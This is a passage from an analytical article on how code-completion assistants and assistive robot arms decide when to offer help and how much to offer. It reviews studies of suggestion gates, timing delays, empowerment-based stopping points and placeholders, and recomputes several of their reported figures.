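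The paper states that the second setting would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, and adds that this is probably an overestimate. The figure is too high because the formula contains a mistake. Out of every 100 suggestions in the test data, programmers accepted 22.5. The gate hides 52.9 of the 100, including 4.6 that programmers accepted (8.7% of those hidden). That leaves 17.9 acceptances among the 47.1 suggestions still shown, a rate of 38%. The published formula treats the 4.6 as a percentage of the acceptances instead of all suggestions, so it subtracts only about one acceptance.

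The same recalculation reduces the gain from the milder setting from 7.2 percentage points to about 5.8:

| Per 100 suggestions | No gate | Hide 25.3% | Hide 52.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 100 | 74.7 | 47.1 |
| Shown and accepted | 22.5 | 21.2 | 17.9 |
| Shown and rejected | 77.5 | 53.5 | 29.2 |
| Acceptance rate, recalculated | 22.5% | 28.3% | 38.0% |
| Acceptance rate, paper's formula | 22.5% | 29.7% | 45.6% |

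The gate still looks worthwhile on the corrected figures, but they show more clearly how many useful suggestions it hides. The stricter setting hides about a fifth of the suggestions that programmers would have accepted. For each of these, it also hides about ten that they would have rejected, compared with 18 for the milder setting. Hiding a group of suggestions that programmers accept 8.7% of the time would save time overall if the threshold were the invented 20%, but would waste time if it were 5%.

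Old logs can't show how people would have behaved if they had seen fewer suggestions. JetBrains ran live tests of a similar two-stage design, in which a trigger model decides whether to request a completion and a filter model decides whether to show it. The filter raised the acceptance rate by 47% for Java, 33% for Python and 48% for Kotlin. These are relative increases, so a rate of 30% would become roughly 40% to 44%. Explicit cancellations, such as pressing Escape, fell by 16% to 37%, but only the fall for Java was statistically significant.

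The share of code that came from completions also fell, by 10% to 14%. None of these falls was statistically significant, but each comparison involved only about 150 to 280 people, and the changes in all three languages were in the direction we would expect from the table above. Programmers were probably interrupted less but also got less code from the editor.

The trigger model had smaller effects in a test with about 3,500 Kotlin programmers, all of whom also had the filter. It raised the acceptance rate by 2.7% and blocked about 20% of the requests it received, but completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues explain that people changed how they used completion, which created more opportunities for it. Predictions from old logs don't account for such changes in behavior.

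### Training a model to hold back

Copilot already had a simpler gate in 2022. The programmer Parth Thakkar discovered it by examining the Copilot software, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The gate combined 11 facts, including the programming language, the last characters before the cursor and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, into a single score. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion. Nobody outside GitHub knew what the score had been trained to predict, but Jackson and colleagues guess that it was the chance that the user would accept the suggestion.

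Jackson and colleagues work on Cursor, a code editor with a completion feature called Tab. They wanted the model that writes the suggestions to learn when to stay silent, without a separate filter. In 2025 they described how they trained it with reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries different outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. In a simplified version of their scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

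0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only if p is above 25%, so a model that maximises it will show a suggestion only then. Engineers can move the threshold by changing the rewards. The real scheme also accounts for the suggestion's length and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The training method needs user reactions to the current model, not an earlier one. Cursor therefore releases an updated model, collects users' acceptances and rejections, and trains the next version on them. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours and produces plenty of data, because Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

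The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. A filter alone could not do as well, because it can only remove suggestions, while training can also improve the ones that remain. Jackson and colleagues do not report whether programmers finished their work sooner.

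GitHub faced the same problem with next edit suggestions, the Copilot feature that can add a `z` coordinate after a programmer renames `Point` to `Point3D`. Engineers first trained its model on pull requests, the sets of finished changes that programmers submit for review. The resulting model was too cautious. It tended to avoid unfinished code and often suggested nothing, because pull requests show the result of editing but not the order of the steps. Pull requests also gave the model almost no examples of when to leave code alone.

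GitHub then recorded volunteers as they edited code and trained the model on those sessions. Later it added reinforcement learning, in which a large reasoning model graded each suggested edit on correctness and how easy the change was to read. When users complained about getting too many suggestions, the engineers added more "no-edit" examples and adjusted the thresholds for showing a suggestion.

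GitHub compared each major release of 2025 with the version then in use. The last column below multiplies the changes in the first two columns, on the assumption that they are relative changes and that the acceptance rate counts only suggestions that appeared:

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate of hiding suggestions | Implied total acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
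| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | no change |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The May release resembles Cursor's result, with fewer suggestions and about the same number of acceptances. The April release shows that a better model can interrupt users more often and still please more of them. By November, the gain in the acceptance rate no longer quite offset the drop in suggestions.

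Some users found that the feature suggested edits before they wanted them, while others wanted suggestions immediately and continuously. A single threshold will therefore suit some people better than others, and GitHub is exploring a version that adapts to each programmer.

### Choosing the moment

*A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) tries to predict when a programmer wants help at all. The plugin used in the study offered completions automatically only at certain trigger points, such as after a full stop or an opening bracket. Programmers could press a keyboard shortcut to request one anywhere else. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise moments when people had either pressed the shortcut or accepted an automatic suggestion.

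They counted a manual request as wanted help even if the programmer then rejected the result. Such requests made up 47% of the wanted help in their test data. A gate trained only on acceptances would have treated them all as failures, although the programmer had asked for a suggestion and may have received a bad one.

In a live test with 34 programmers, the classifier that scored best on the researchers' measure, which weighted timing and quality equally, blocked 34% of requests but barely changed the acceptance rate. The rate was 1.44%, compared with 1.42% when nearly every request went through. Blocking a third of requests at random would also have left it about the same. Another classifier, modelled on Copilot's 2022 filter, lowered the rate to 0.62%. Acceptance was probably so rare because the plugin now offered completions at any cursor position and relied on small language models.

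Waiting for a fixed pause in typing can achieve more. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, gave a coding assistant to researchers and developers at their university, nine of whom used it regularly. At first, it requested a suggestion after every keystroke, and people accepted 4.9% of 5,460 suggestions. It then waited until the programmer had stopped typing for 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, depending on the day, and the acceptance rate rose to 15.4%.

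In the final phase, a controller adjusted the delay every minute using this formula:

delay = base delay × (1 − K × S)

S runs from −1, when the programmer has accepted no suggestions in the last minute, to +1, when they have accepted all of them. K sets how far the delay can move from its base. For someone writing new code, the base delay was 1.1 seconds and K was 0.27, so the delay could range from 0.8 to 1.4 seconds. The formula gives about 1.17 seconds at an acceptance rate of 15% and about 0.86 at 40%. When a language model classified the last minute's activity as debugging, the range rose to 1.0–1.6 seconds. The delay could change by at most 0.1 seconds a minute, so that users wouldn't notice sudden jumps.

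With this controller, the acceptance rate reached 18.6%. The share of rejections that came within 0.3 seconds, too fast to have read the suggestion, fell from 8.7% with no delay to 1.3% with fixed delays and 0.4% with the controller. Most of the improvement therefore came from waiting for any pause at all. The controller's extra 3.2 points in acceptance rate are only just statistically significant, even if each suggestion is treated as independent, and they aren't independent because they all came from the same nine people. The phases also ran one after another, so changes in people's work or habits could explain some of the difference.

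If the programmer starts typing again before the time is up, the next suggestion can use the extra code. But like the fixed delay in Visual Studio Code, the controller doesn't adjust for how obvious the goal already is.

The same researchers also tested a gate that uses only the developer's behaviour, such as typing speed, pauses, undo commands and file switching, and not the code. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, report that it cut requests to the language model by about 35% and raised the acceptance rate from 18.4% to 34.2%, again with nine regular users.

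The gate's filtering can't explain all of that increase. If it had blocked 35 of every 100 suggestions without losing any acceptances, the 18.4 acceptances would be spread over 65 suggestions, a rate of 28.3%. Something else must have changed between the two periods, such as the tasks, the rest of the assistant or how people responded to it. The study had no group that continued without the gate, so it can't separate these explanations.

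### What an acceptance means

As with the writing assistants, an acceptance shows only what the person was willing to use. A rejection is harder to interpret because the suggestion may be wrong, or right but badly timed. Mozannar and colleagues tested how much the programmer's situation matters, using data from 21 people who had reviewed their coding sessions and labelled what they were doing at each point. The participants chose from 12 labels, such as checking a suggestion or thinking about new code.

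A model predicted whether people would accept a suggestion with 61.9% accuracy without the labels and 83.6% with them. Acceptance therefore depends heavily on what the programmer is doing, as well as on whether the code matches their goal. The labels may overstate the effect, because people added them afterwards, when they already knew whether they had accepted the suggestion. A code editor also doesn't have these labels and would have to infer them from the programmer's behaviour.

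The telemetry can record a suggestion as rejected even though the user typed it out. For *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built Clover, a completion tool that logs user actions in more detail, and tested it with 55 students in a first-year programming course. Thirty-four typed out at least one suggestion character by character instead of pressing Tab. A tool that counts only Tab presses as acceptances would record those suggestions as rejected.

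Acceptances can be just as misleading, because if a log ends at the Tab press, every accepted suggestion looks like a success. By Clover's definitions, students left an average of 17 suggestions unchanged after pressing Tab and immediately edited another 18. Some of those edits may have been small corrections to useful code, while others may have replaced most of it.

Clover also showed students some deliberately wrong suggestions. For example, when a student needed `count++` to increase a counter, Clover might suggest `count--`, which decreases it. Students who pressed Tab more often accepted more of these wrong suggestions, with a correlation of 0.73. Some correlation is expected, since anyone who accepts nearly everything will accept the wrong suggestions too. But if frequent users of Tab had just been receiving more good suggestions, they could have accepted those and rejected the bad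 ones.

Tab use was almost unrelated to how many of the task's tests a student's program passed (correlation −0.10). The students worked on a single problem, and most were beginners; experienced programmers may check suggestions more carefully. Still, a rising acceptance rate could mean that suggestions have improved or that people have stopped reading them.

Another problem with maximising acceptance is that it favours short suggestions. Suppose a function has five lines and each suggested line has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all five are right is only 59%. A system designed to maximise acceptance would therefore offer the function one line at a time, even if the programmer would prefer to check it all at once.

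Mozannar and colleagues found signs of this bias in an experiment on 164 Python problems with known solutions. They cut each solution off at every possible point and scored the fragments with a model trained on Copilot acceptances. When the model had the problem's description and at least one line of the solution, the highest-scoring fragment fell within the first fifth of the solution in over 60 problems. In at least 40, it was a single token (a word or part of a word). The bias disappeared when the model had only the description. The model was trained on Copilot's own suggestions, many of which may have been short, so other training data might produce a weaker effect.

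A short suggestion can be a good choice if the programmer is about to make a decision that the editor can't predict. The Empower method accounts for such decisions when setting where a suggestion stops, whereas the acceptance model selected short fragments only because people accept them more often.

### Learning from suggestions that never appeared

A gate that hides suggestions also hides the evidence that could show it was wrong. Tang and colleagues call this *selective feedback*, because the assistant records reactions to the help it offers but can't observe how people would have reacted to the help it withholds. For example, a gate might stop showing suggestions in test files after a programmer rejects a few poor ones there. If the completion model later improves, the gate won't record the acceptances that would reveal the change.

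When JetBrains trained its gates, data collected while an old gate was running contained only the suggestions that gate had let through, so engineers had to switch the gate off to collect unbiased examples. Users then had a noticeably worse experience, which limited how much data the company could collect for the filter.

A less disruptive method is to show a small random share of the suggestions the gate would normally hide. If the assistant shows 5% of them, later calculations can count each reaction 20 times to represent the suggestions that stayed hidden. Tang and colleagues point out that this works only if the assistant records the probability of each choice and that probability was never zero. If the gate always hides a certain kind of suggestion, reweighting can't recover the missing reactions. Random display also means knowingly interrupting people with suggestions they will probably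 reject, which is acceptable for grey text but not for an assistant that deletes files.

The delay controller wrongly treats missing evidence as rejection. If the programmer has neither accepted nor rejected anything in the last minute, the formula sets the acceptance rate to zero. A minute without suggestions therefore lengthens the delay as much as a minute in which the programmer rejected every suggestion.

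Manual requests fill part of the gap. A programmer who presses the shortcut after the editor has stayed silent is indicating that it should have made a suggestion. Mozannar and colleagues recommend keeping this shortcut so that users can override the gate. But people don't always bother to ask, and they may not know that the editor had a good suggestion ready.

An editor could also learn by comparing a hidden suggestion with what the programmer writes next. The 2024 trigger-point study recorded the code around the cursor 30 seconds after each completion and used it to judge the quality of accepted suggestions. The same comparison would show which hidden suggestions were correct. It would also be better evidence of the programmer's goal than an acceptance, because a hidden suggestion can't influence the code. The comparison wouldn't show whether the programmer would have welcomed the interruption,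 and it isn't possible if a preliminary model stopped the editor from generating a suggestion.

### Saving attention and learning the goal

A display gate can help in two different situations. Suppose two programmers have each typed `function loadUsers() {`, and the editor estimates a 10% chance that each will accept its suggestion. One knows exactly what to write and is typing too fast to look at a suggestion. The other has stopped to think, and the editor can't tell whether they want to read a file or call a server. The editor should wait until the first programmer pauses, and until the second types something that gives more evidence of what they want, such as `const response =`.

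An acceptance-based gate hides the suggestion from both and doesn't distinguish between the reasons. The live tests mostly measured savings in attention (fewer rejections and cancellations) and computing power. None measured how much the editor's guess about the goal improved after it observed another action. Jackson and colleagues note that even a perfect model sometimes lacks the information to predict what a programmer will do, and that it should then suggest nothing. But their simplified reward scheme always assigns 0 to silence, however much the next keystroke might reveal.

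*Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) does include the value of seeing the next keystroke. It covers ordinary text rather than code, and its system has an explicit "wait" action. In one analysis, the user has typed "th" and is equally likely to be typing "this" or "they", and the next letter will show which.

Let one unit of time be the time it takes to type one letter. Suppose that looking at a suggestion takes 0.1 units and reading it takes another 0.4 per letter. If the system suggests a word's last two letters now and is right, the user gains 2 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.1 units. If it is wrong, the user loses 0.9. When both outcomes are equally likely, the average gain is 0.1, so a system that looks only one step ahead would show the suggestion.

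A system that looks further ahead would wait. The third letter identifies the word, so the system can then supply the last letter, for a gain of 1 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.5. If it guesses now and is wrong, it can still make that later suggestion, which raises the average value of guessing now to 0.35, still less than the value of waiting. The reasoning is the same as in the comparison of acting, asking and waiting for the programmer, but applied to a single keystroke.

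The advantage was small once Chitnis and colleagues moved beyond a two-word vocabulary. With 500 common words, the one-step and farsighted systems disagreed in at most about 2% of situations, even when the researchers chose the reading delays that produced the most disagreement. They then measured the real delays by having nine people type sentences with and without suggestions. A correct suggestion slowed the next keystroke by about 9 milliseconds and a wrong one by about 50, whatever its length.

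With these values, the fastest policy in simulation was to show the most likely word every time. The simulation assumed that writing a letter takes 521 milliseconds, a figure from a device that reads handwriting through muscle signals. For a fast typist, the interruption would be longer relative to the time needed to type a letter. The simulated user accepted every correct suggestion and never made a typing error.

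Wrong single-word suggestions may waste too little time to justify withholding them, although Chitnis and colleagues note that real users dislike constant suggestions. The nine participants were copying sentences the researchers gave them, so they never had to decide what to write. A programmer has to work out what a suggested function does, which takes far longer than 50 milliseconds and may interrupt a decision they were still making.

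## Choosing where a suggestion should stop

A display gate shows or hides a whole suggestion, but a suggestion can be right at the start and wrong further on. After `function loadUsers() {`, the editor can safely indent the next line and write `const`. The next word could be `response` if the users come from a server, or something else if they come from a file. The editor could write the predictable part, stop there and leave the choice to the programmer. To do that, it needs a way to detect where the programmer has a real choice. Some researchers have used *empowerment* for this, a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens next.

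### Measuring influence in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed the measure as a general aim for animals and robots. They took the idea partly from the board game Othello, in which players do better on average when they have more moves available. Having many moves is no help if they all lead to the same result, so Klyubin and colleagues measured how much a later state shows about the actions that came before it. This is the *mutual information* between actions and states:

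I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S)

A is the action or sequence of actions, S is the later state, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice between four has 2 bits. H(A | S) is the uncertainty about the action that remains after the later state is known. Empowerment is the highest mutual information between A and S that any way of choosing the actions could produce.

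If a person can step in four directions, each leading to a different square, their empowerment is 2 bits. If walls block two of the directions, trying either one leaves the person where they are, so only three results are possible and their empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A helper who removes the walls restores the 2 bits without knowing where the person wants to go.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) tested this kind of help in a simulated grid where heavy blocks surrounded a person and a robot could move the blocks. A robot that inferred the person's goal always succeeded when one of its two candidate goals was correct. Its success rate fell to 55% when neither candidate was correct, and to 50% when it treated every square as a possible goal. In the failures, the robot put a block on the true goal. The person then stood beside the block and did nothing, so the robot got no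 more evidence and never moved it. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 with the goal-inferring robot when one of its two candidates was correct.

Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with help from two automated copilots. One was trained with a bonus for keeping a wide range of final positions within reach, a rough substitute for empowerment. People landed successfully 33% of the time with that copilot and 17% with the other. When the bonus was too large, though, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered.

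Later work counted only the influence that people actually use. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, defined *effective empowerment* as the mutual information produced by the person's real behaviour, not by the best possible way of choosing actions. They tested it with simulated players, not real people, in Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen. In one kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the cook put an onion in an empty pot, then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full.

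Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a minimum for the person's average reward. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, which is rarely true. People also choose goals that reduce their options, such as having a child, which limits where a family can travel on holiday. An assistant shouldn't try to stop them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant can reduce a bystander's influence while helping its user.

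### How Empower finds the stopping point

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to code completion with a method called Empower. They wanted to prevent a common annoyance, in which a programmer accepts a large block of code and then has to repair the part that rests on a wrong assumption. The method prepares its training examples in four steps:

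1. Take a program that someone has already written and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability of each token that follows the cut, given all the text before that token.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, one token at a time, and keep the longest stretch whose product stays above a cutoff.
4. Train the assistant to produce that stretch when it sees the text before the cut.

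The cutoff is 2^(−η), where η (eta) is a number the engineer chooses. In symbols, the method keeps the largest number of tokens i for which:

−log₂ P(next i tokens | text so far) < η

Suppose the cut falls straight after `function loadUsers() {` in a program that goes on to call a server. With invented probabilities and a cutoff of 0.80, the calculation is:

| Next token | Probability | Product so far | Keep it? |
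|---|---|---|---|
| New line | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Indentation | 0.98 | 0.93 | Yes |
| `const` | 0.90 | 0.84 | Yes |
| `response` | 0.30 | 0.25 | No |

The assistant therefore learns to write three tokens and stop, although the original program continued with `response`. The scoring happens before training, so the assistant doesn't need to repeat it while someone is typing.

We can think of η as a limit on a suggestion's total surprise, in bits. A cutoff of 0.80 allows about 0.32 bits. The first three tokens add up to 0.26 bits, and `response` alone would add another 1.74. Because the limit applies to the whole suggestion, the assistant may also stop where there is no choice to make. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the product falls below 0.80 at the fifth token, even though that token is as predictable as the four before it.

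The connection with empowerment comes from the formula for mutual information. The programmer's next token can't have more influence on the later text, in bits, than the uncertainty about that token. If a language model can predict the token easily, the programmer gains little influence by typing it, so the assistant may as well type it. But a token can be hard to predict and still make no difference to anything that matters. Ellis and colleagues also estimate the uncertainty from the single continuation in the stored program, which they acknowledge is rough.

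### Tests with simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues trained assistants on attempted solutions to 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a competitive-programming site. The method is intended for text written by people, but the language model Gemma 3 wrote these solutions. Gemma 3 also simulated the programmer in the main tests, so the assistants had already been trained on its style.

The tests used 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. In each round, the assistant made a suggestion, and the simulated programmer accepted or rejected it and then added up to ten tokens. With a cutoff of about 0.80, the results for an assistant based on Llama 3.1, a small language model, were:

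| Assistant | Problems solved | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Empower | 17.6% | 67.0% |
| Untrained, no length limit | 6.4% | 38.3% |
| Untrained, at most 10 tokens | 6.4% | 64.9% |
| Trained to write the next 10 tokens | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Trained to write the next 20 tokens | 7.0% | 23.1% |

Limiting the untrained assistant to ten tokens made its suggestions almost as acceptable as Empower's, but the programmer solved no more problems. Training on stretches of a fixed length didn't help much either. These comparisons suggest that Empower's benefit came from where its suggestions stopped, not just from keeping them short or training on similar code.

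Empower also led to the most solved problems with two other assistants and with a larger Llama model as the programmer, but its advantage varied a lot. In one of those combinations, the programmer solved 21.8% of problems with Empower and 19.8% with the best alternative, a difference about as large as the standard error of either figure. The abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a trained baseline, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's tables because only one pairing of assistant and programmer shows a gain that large.

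The test probably favoured stopping early because the simulated programmer couldn't change code already in the program. Any mistake it accepted was permanent, whereas a person could delete it. The simulated programmer also never worked alone, so the comparison ranks the assistants but doesn't show whether any of them was better than no help.

### A blinded study with 18 people

Ellis and colleagues then compared Empower with the untrained Llama assistant, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Eighteen people each worked on one of two short Python problems, simulating either a player crossing a grid with lava or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They worked alone for up to 25 minutes, then with each assistant for up to 15 minutes. The order of the assistants was random, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

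Fourteen of the 18 (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more in practice. Eleven thought its suggestions were more relevant, which could easily be due to chance. The editor's logs showed these differences:

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Acceptance rate | 8.08% | 6.18% |
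| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Implied acceptances per person | about 17 | about 21 |
| Implied rejections per person | about 191 | about 312 |

The last two rows come from multiplying the number of suggestions by the acceptance rate. People accepted slightly fewer suggestions in total from Empower, even though its acceptance rate was higher. But they also had about 120 fewer unwanted suggestions to ignore and less accepted code to delete. Most evidently found this a good trade, but Ellis and colleagues don't report whether they finished sooner or passed more tests.

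Ellis and colleagues used a much looser cutoff in the study than in the simulations. They set η to 4 instead of 0.32, which lowers the cutoff from about 80% to 6.25%, after a pilot in which people tended to prefer the higher setting. With this cutoff, the assistant would keep `response` in the `loadUsers` example and continue. It could guess at three successive choices between two equally likely options and stop only before the fourth. The people in the study therefore preferred an assistant that still made many guesses for them, and the result is weak evidence of how they would like one that stopped at the first real choice.

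It is also hard to tell why participants preferred Empower because, compared with the other assistant, it had extra training on contest solutions, made shorter suggestions and chose its stopping points differently. The simulations included assistants that helped to separate these explanations, but the study with people did not. With 18 participants and two problems, that study is reasonable evidence that people like a more restrained assistant, but much weaker evidence for Empower's way of choosing where to stop.

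Contest problems also have complete specifications and short, self-contained answers, whereas everyday code depends on other files, local conventions and unwritten requirements. Ellis and colleagues expect that everyday code may need a better model for estimating what the programmer will type.

### What the programmer's next action reveals

Stopping at an uncertain point can also help the assistant learn the programmer's goal. The mutual information formula applies to goals as well as later states, so on average the programmer's next action can't reveal more about the goal than the assistant's uncertainty about that action.

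In the earlier example, where the editor put the chance of a server at 40%, it should have expected the line `const response =` 27% of the time. Seeing whether the programmer types that line gives an average of about 0.28 bits of information about the goal, out of 0.97 bits of initial uncertainty. If the editor were 99% sure that the programmer would type a particular piece of text, seeing whether they did could give at most 0.08 bits on average. So when the editor writes `const` itself, it saves the programmer some typing and loses almost no evidence about the goal.

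Stopping before `response` also gives the assistant better evidence of what the programmer intends, because the programmer chooses the word without being influenced by a suggestion. The looser cutoff loses some of this advantage, because the suggestion can include the revealing word. This benefit follows from the mathematics but is untested for Empower, because Ellis and colleagues did not measure how much the assistant's predictions improved after people made their own choices.

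Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove a more general version of the link in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They show that a person's empowerment is an upper limit on how much an observer can learn about their goal from what happens. If a person's actions change nothing, an observer can't learn their goal from the effects of those actions.

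High empowerment doesn't guarantee that a person's goal will become clear or that they can reach it. In one example, a person has three steps and four possible goals. A robot can let them flip any of seven irrelevant switches while blocking every route to a goal, which gives them 9 bits of empowerment. If it instead freezes the switches and opens the routes, they have only 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would choose the switches, leaving the person unable to reach a goal or reveal one by trying.

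### Choices that don't matter

Many choices in code don't affect what the program does. For example, a programmer might be equally likely to call a loop counter `i` or `index`. Empower with the stricter cutoff would stop at this choice, just as it would at the choice between a file and a server. Calculating effective empowerment exactly wouldn't solve the problem, because Ellis and colleagues define the later state as later text, and the counter's name will appear repeatedly in that text.

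*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) found, in an experiment with 30 programmers, that highlighting the tokens to which the model had given the lowest probability was no better than highlighting nothing. When the highlights instead marked tokens that another model expected people to edit, participants changed those tokens more often and rated the highlights as more helpful. Highlighting is not the same as stopping, but the result suggests that what people are likely to change is a better guide to their real choices than a language model's uncertainty.

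An assistant can also fail to stop at a choice that matters. If 95% of similar programs sort a list in ascending order, a language model may assign ascending order a high probability, and the assistant will then write it even for a programmer who wants descending order. Empower doesn't list possible goals or estimate which one this programmer has. Once the programmer types `response`, the next suggestion can reflect that word, but only because it is now part of the text.

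### Leaving a blank and continuing

An assistant can leave a blank at an uncertain point and write what follows, instead of stopping there. Zhu, Chen and colleagues developed this approach at Tencent after analysing 3 million uses of code completion (*From Guessing to Placeholding*, 2026). Many suggestions were wrong only in places: in 61% of cases, people either edited a suggestion after accepting it or rejected one that was over 80% similar to the code they went on to write.

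Their assistant puts a placeholder in those places, and the programmer moves between the placeholders with the Tab key. If a correct guess costs the programmer nothing, the assistant should leave a blank when:

probability of the best guess < 1 − (cost of filling a blank / cost of correcting a mistake)

If filling a blank takes the user one second and correcting a mistake takes four, the assistant should write its best guess only when that guess is at least 75% likely to be right. This is the same as Horvitz's threshold, except that the assistant leaves a blank instead of doing nothing.

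When Zhu and colleagues replaced tokens with blanks at a fixed threshold of confidence or entropy, the unhelpful blanks cancelled out the benefit of the helpful ones. Training models on the places where users had changed earlier suggestions worked better, which fits the finding that likely edits are a better guide than low probability. Empower also uses a fixed cutoff, but it does so to prepare training examples rather than to cut off suggestions as they appear, so the poor result with fixed thresholds doesn't directly apply to it.

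Zhu and colleagues report that their training reduced estimated editing effort by 19% to 50%, though blanks account for only part of the reduction. For one model, training on users' final code without blanks lowered the effort score from 60.8 to 39.3. Training with blanks lowered it to 37.7, and reinforcement learning then brought it to 36.4.

A live test gives stronger support for leaving blanks. Across 1.8 million interactions, Zhu and colleagues compared the new assistant with one that always wrote complete code. Average keystrokes and edits per completion fell from 4.9 to 3.1, and the time spent reading and editing fell from 3.3 seconds to 2.3. The new assistant's suggestions were slightly longer, so these reductions didn't come from offering less code.

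The live test didn't include an assistant that stopped early. Whether it's better to stop or to leave a blank and continue probably depends on how much of the later code relies on the missing choice. If the assistant doesn't know how many times a loop should run, it can leave the number blank and still write the body of the loop. In `loadUsers`, nearly every line after `const` depends on whether the users are in a file or on a server, so the assistant could write little of use after the blank.

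## Robots that help while the user steers

When a person steers a robot arm towards a table with several objects on it, the robot can help with the part of the movement that is the same for every object and leave the rest to the person, much like leaving a blank in a line of code. The robot can also vary how strongly it helps from moment to moment, because it and the person are moving the same arm.

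Many users of assistive robot arms have a disability that limits the use of their own arms. A robot's hand can move in three directions and turn around three axes, but a joystick often controls only two of these six movements at a time. The user presses a button to switch between *control modes*, for example from sliding the hand across the table to raising and lowering it. Someone who can't use a joystick may steer with switches in a headrest, which control one movement at a time. Picking up a cup this way is slow and tedious.

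Asking the user to name the goal in advance doesn't always work. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* that some goals lie on a continuum, such as where to put an object down or how large a bite of food to cut. Most robots in this field therefore infer the goal from how the user steers.

### Predicting one goal and blending

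Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, describe assistance as a mixture of two commands:

arm's movement = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command

The robot predicts which object the user wants and works out how it would reach it. The number α (alpha) is the robot's share of control, from 0 to 1, and it usually rises with the robot's confidence in its prediction. Suppose the user pushes the arm forward at 4 centimetres a second, while the robot would move it to the right at the same speed. Each second, the arm moves 3 centimetres forward and 1 to the right if α is 0.25, or 1 forward and 3 to the right if α is 0.75. When α is 0, the robot waits, leaving the steering to the user while it keeps updating its prediction. This way of combining the two movements is still common, according to a review by Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), *Human-Centered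 Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*.

*Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee, 2013) tested how readily a robot should take control. Eight students moved their own arms to guide a robot called HERB towards the farther of two objects. On a "timid" setting, the robot's share of control rose with its confidence but never became total. On an "aggressive" setting, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. The researchers made the robot pursue the right object in half of the tasks and the wrong one in the rest.

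The timid setting was faster overall because the robot made so many wrong predictions. Dragan and colleagues estimate that the aggressive setting would be faster if the robot were wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. This implies that taking over wrongly lost about five times as much time as taking over correctly saved. The equivalent threshold in Horvitz's formula is 84%, but this is a rough estimate because the study had only eight participants.

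People's preferences depended on more than speed. When the task was easy and the robot was right, users were evenly split between the timid and aggressive settings. Some chose the timid one, even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Dragan and Srinivasa's *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, another account of the experiment, reports that users stopped trusting the aggressive setting after seeing it make a mistake, and that they couldn't tell from the robot's movement whether it was heading for the right object.

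A blending robot also gives little help until it can single out one goal, which may not happen until the arm has nearly reached it. When Javdani and colleagues had people steer a fork towards one of several bites of food, the blending robot took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to help, and it helped only 31% of the time. Blending can also produce a command that is worse than either the user's or the robot's alone. If a jug stands in the way, the user may steer left around it while the robot steers right, and the average of the two commands sends the arm straight into the jug.

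### Helping where the goals agree

Javdani and colleagues designed their 2015 system to help without choosing a single goal. For each possible movement, the robot estimates the cost of completing the task under each goal, then averages these costs using its belief:

expected cost of a movement = sum over goals of P(goal) × cost of the movement for that goal

The robot makes the movement with the lowest expected penalty. There may be several ways to grasp an object (16 for a ball in one illustration), and the robot counts only the one with the lowest penalty. Javdani and colleagues also add a penalty for departing from the user's command, because earlier research suggested that people like to stay in control.

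Suppose two cups stand on a table, one ahead to the left and the other ahead to the right, and the user has let go of the joystick for a moment. The penalties below are invented. Each is the time needed, plus half a point if the robot moves when the user hasn't asked it to.

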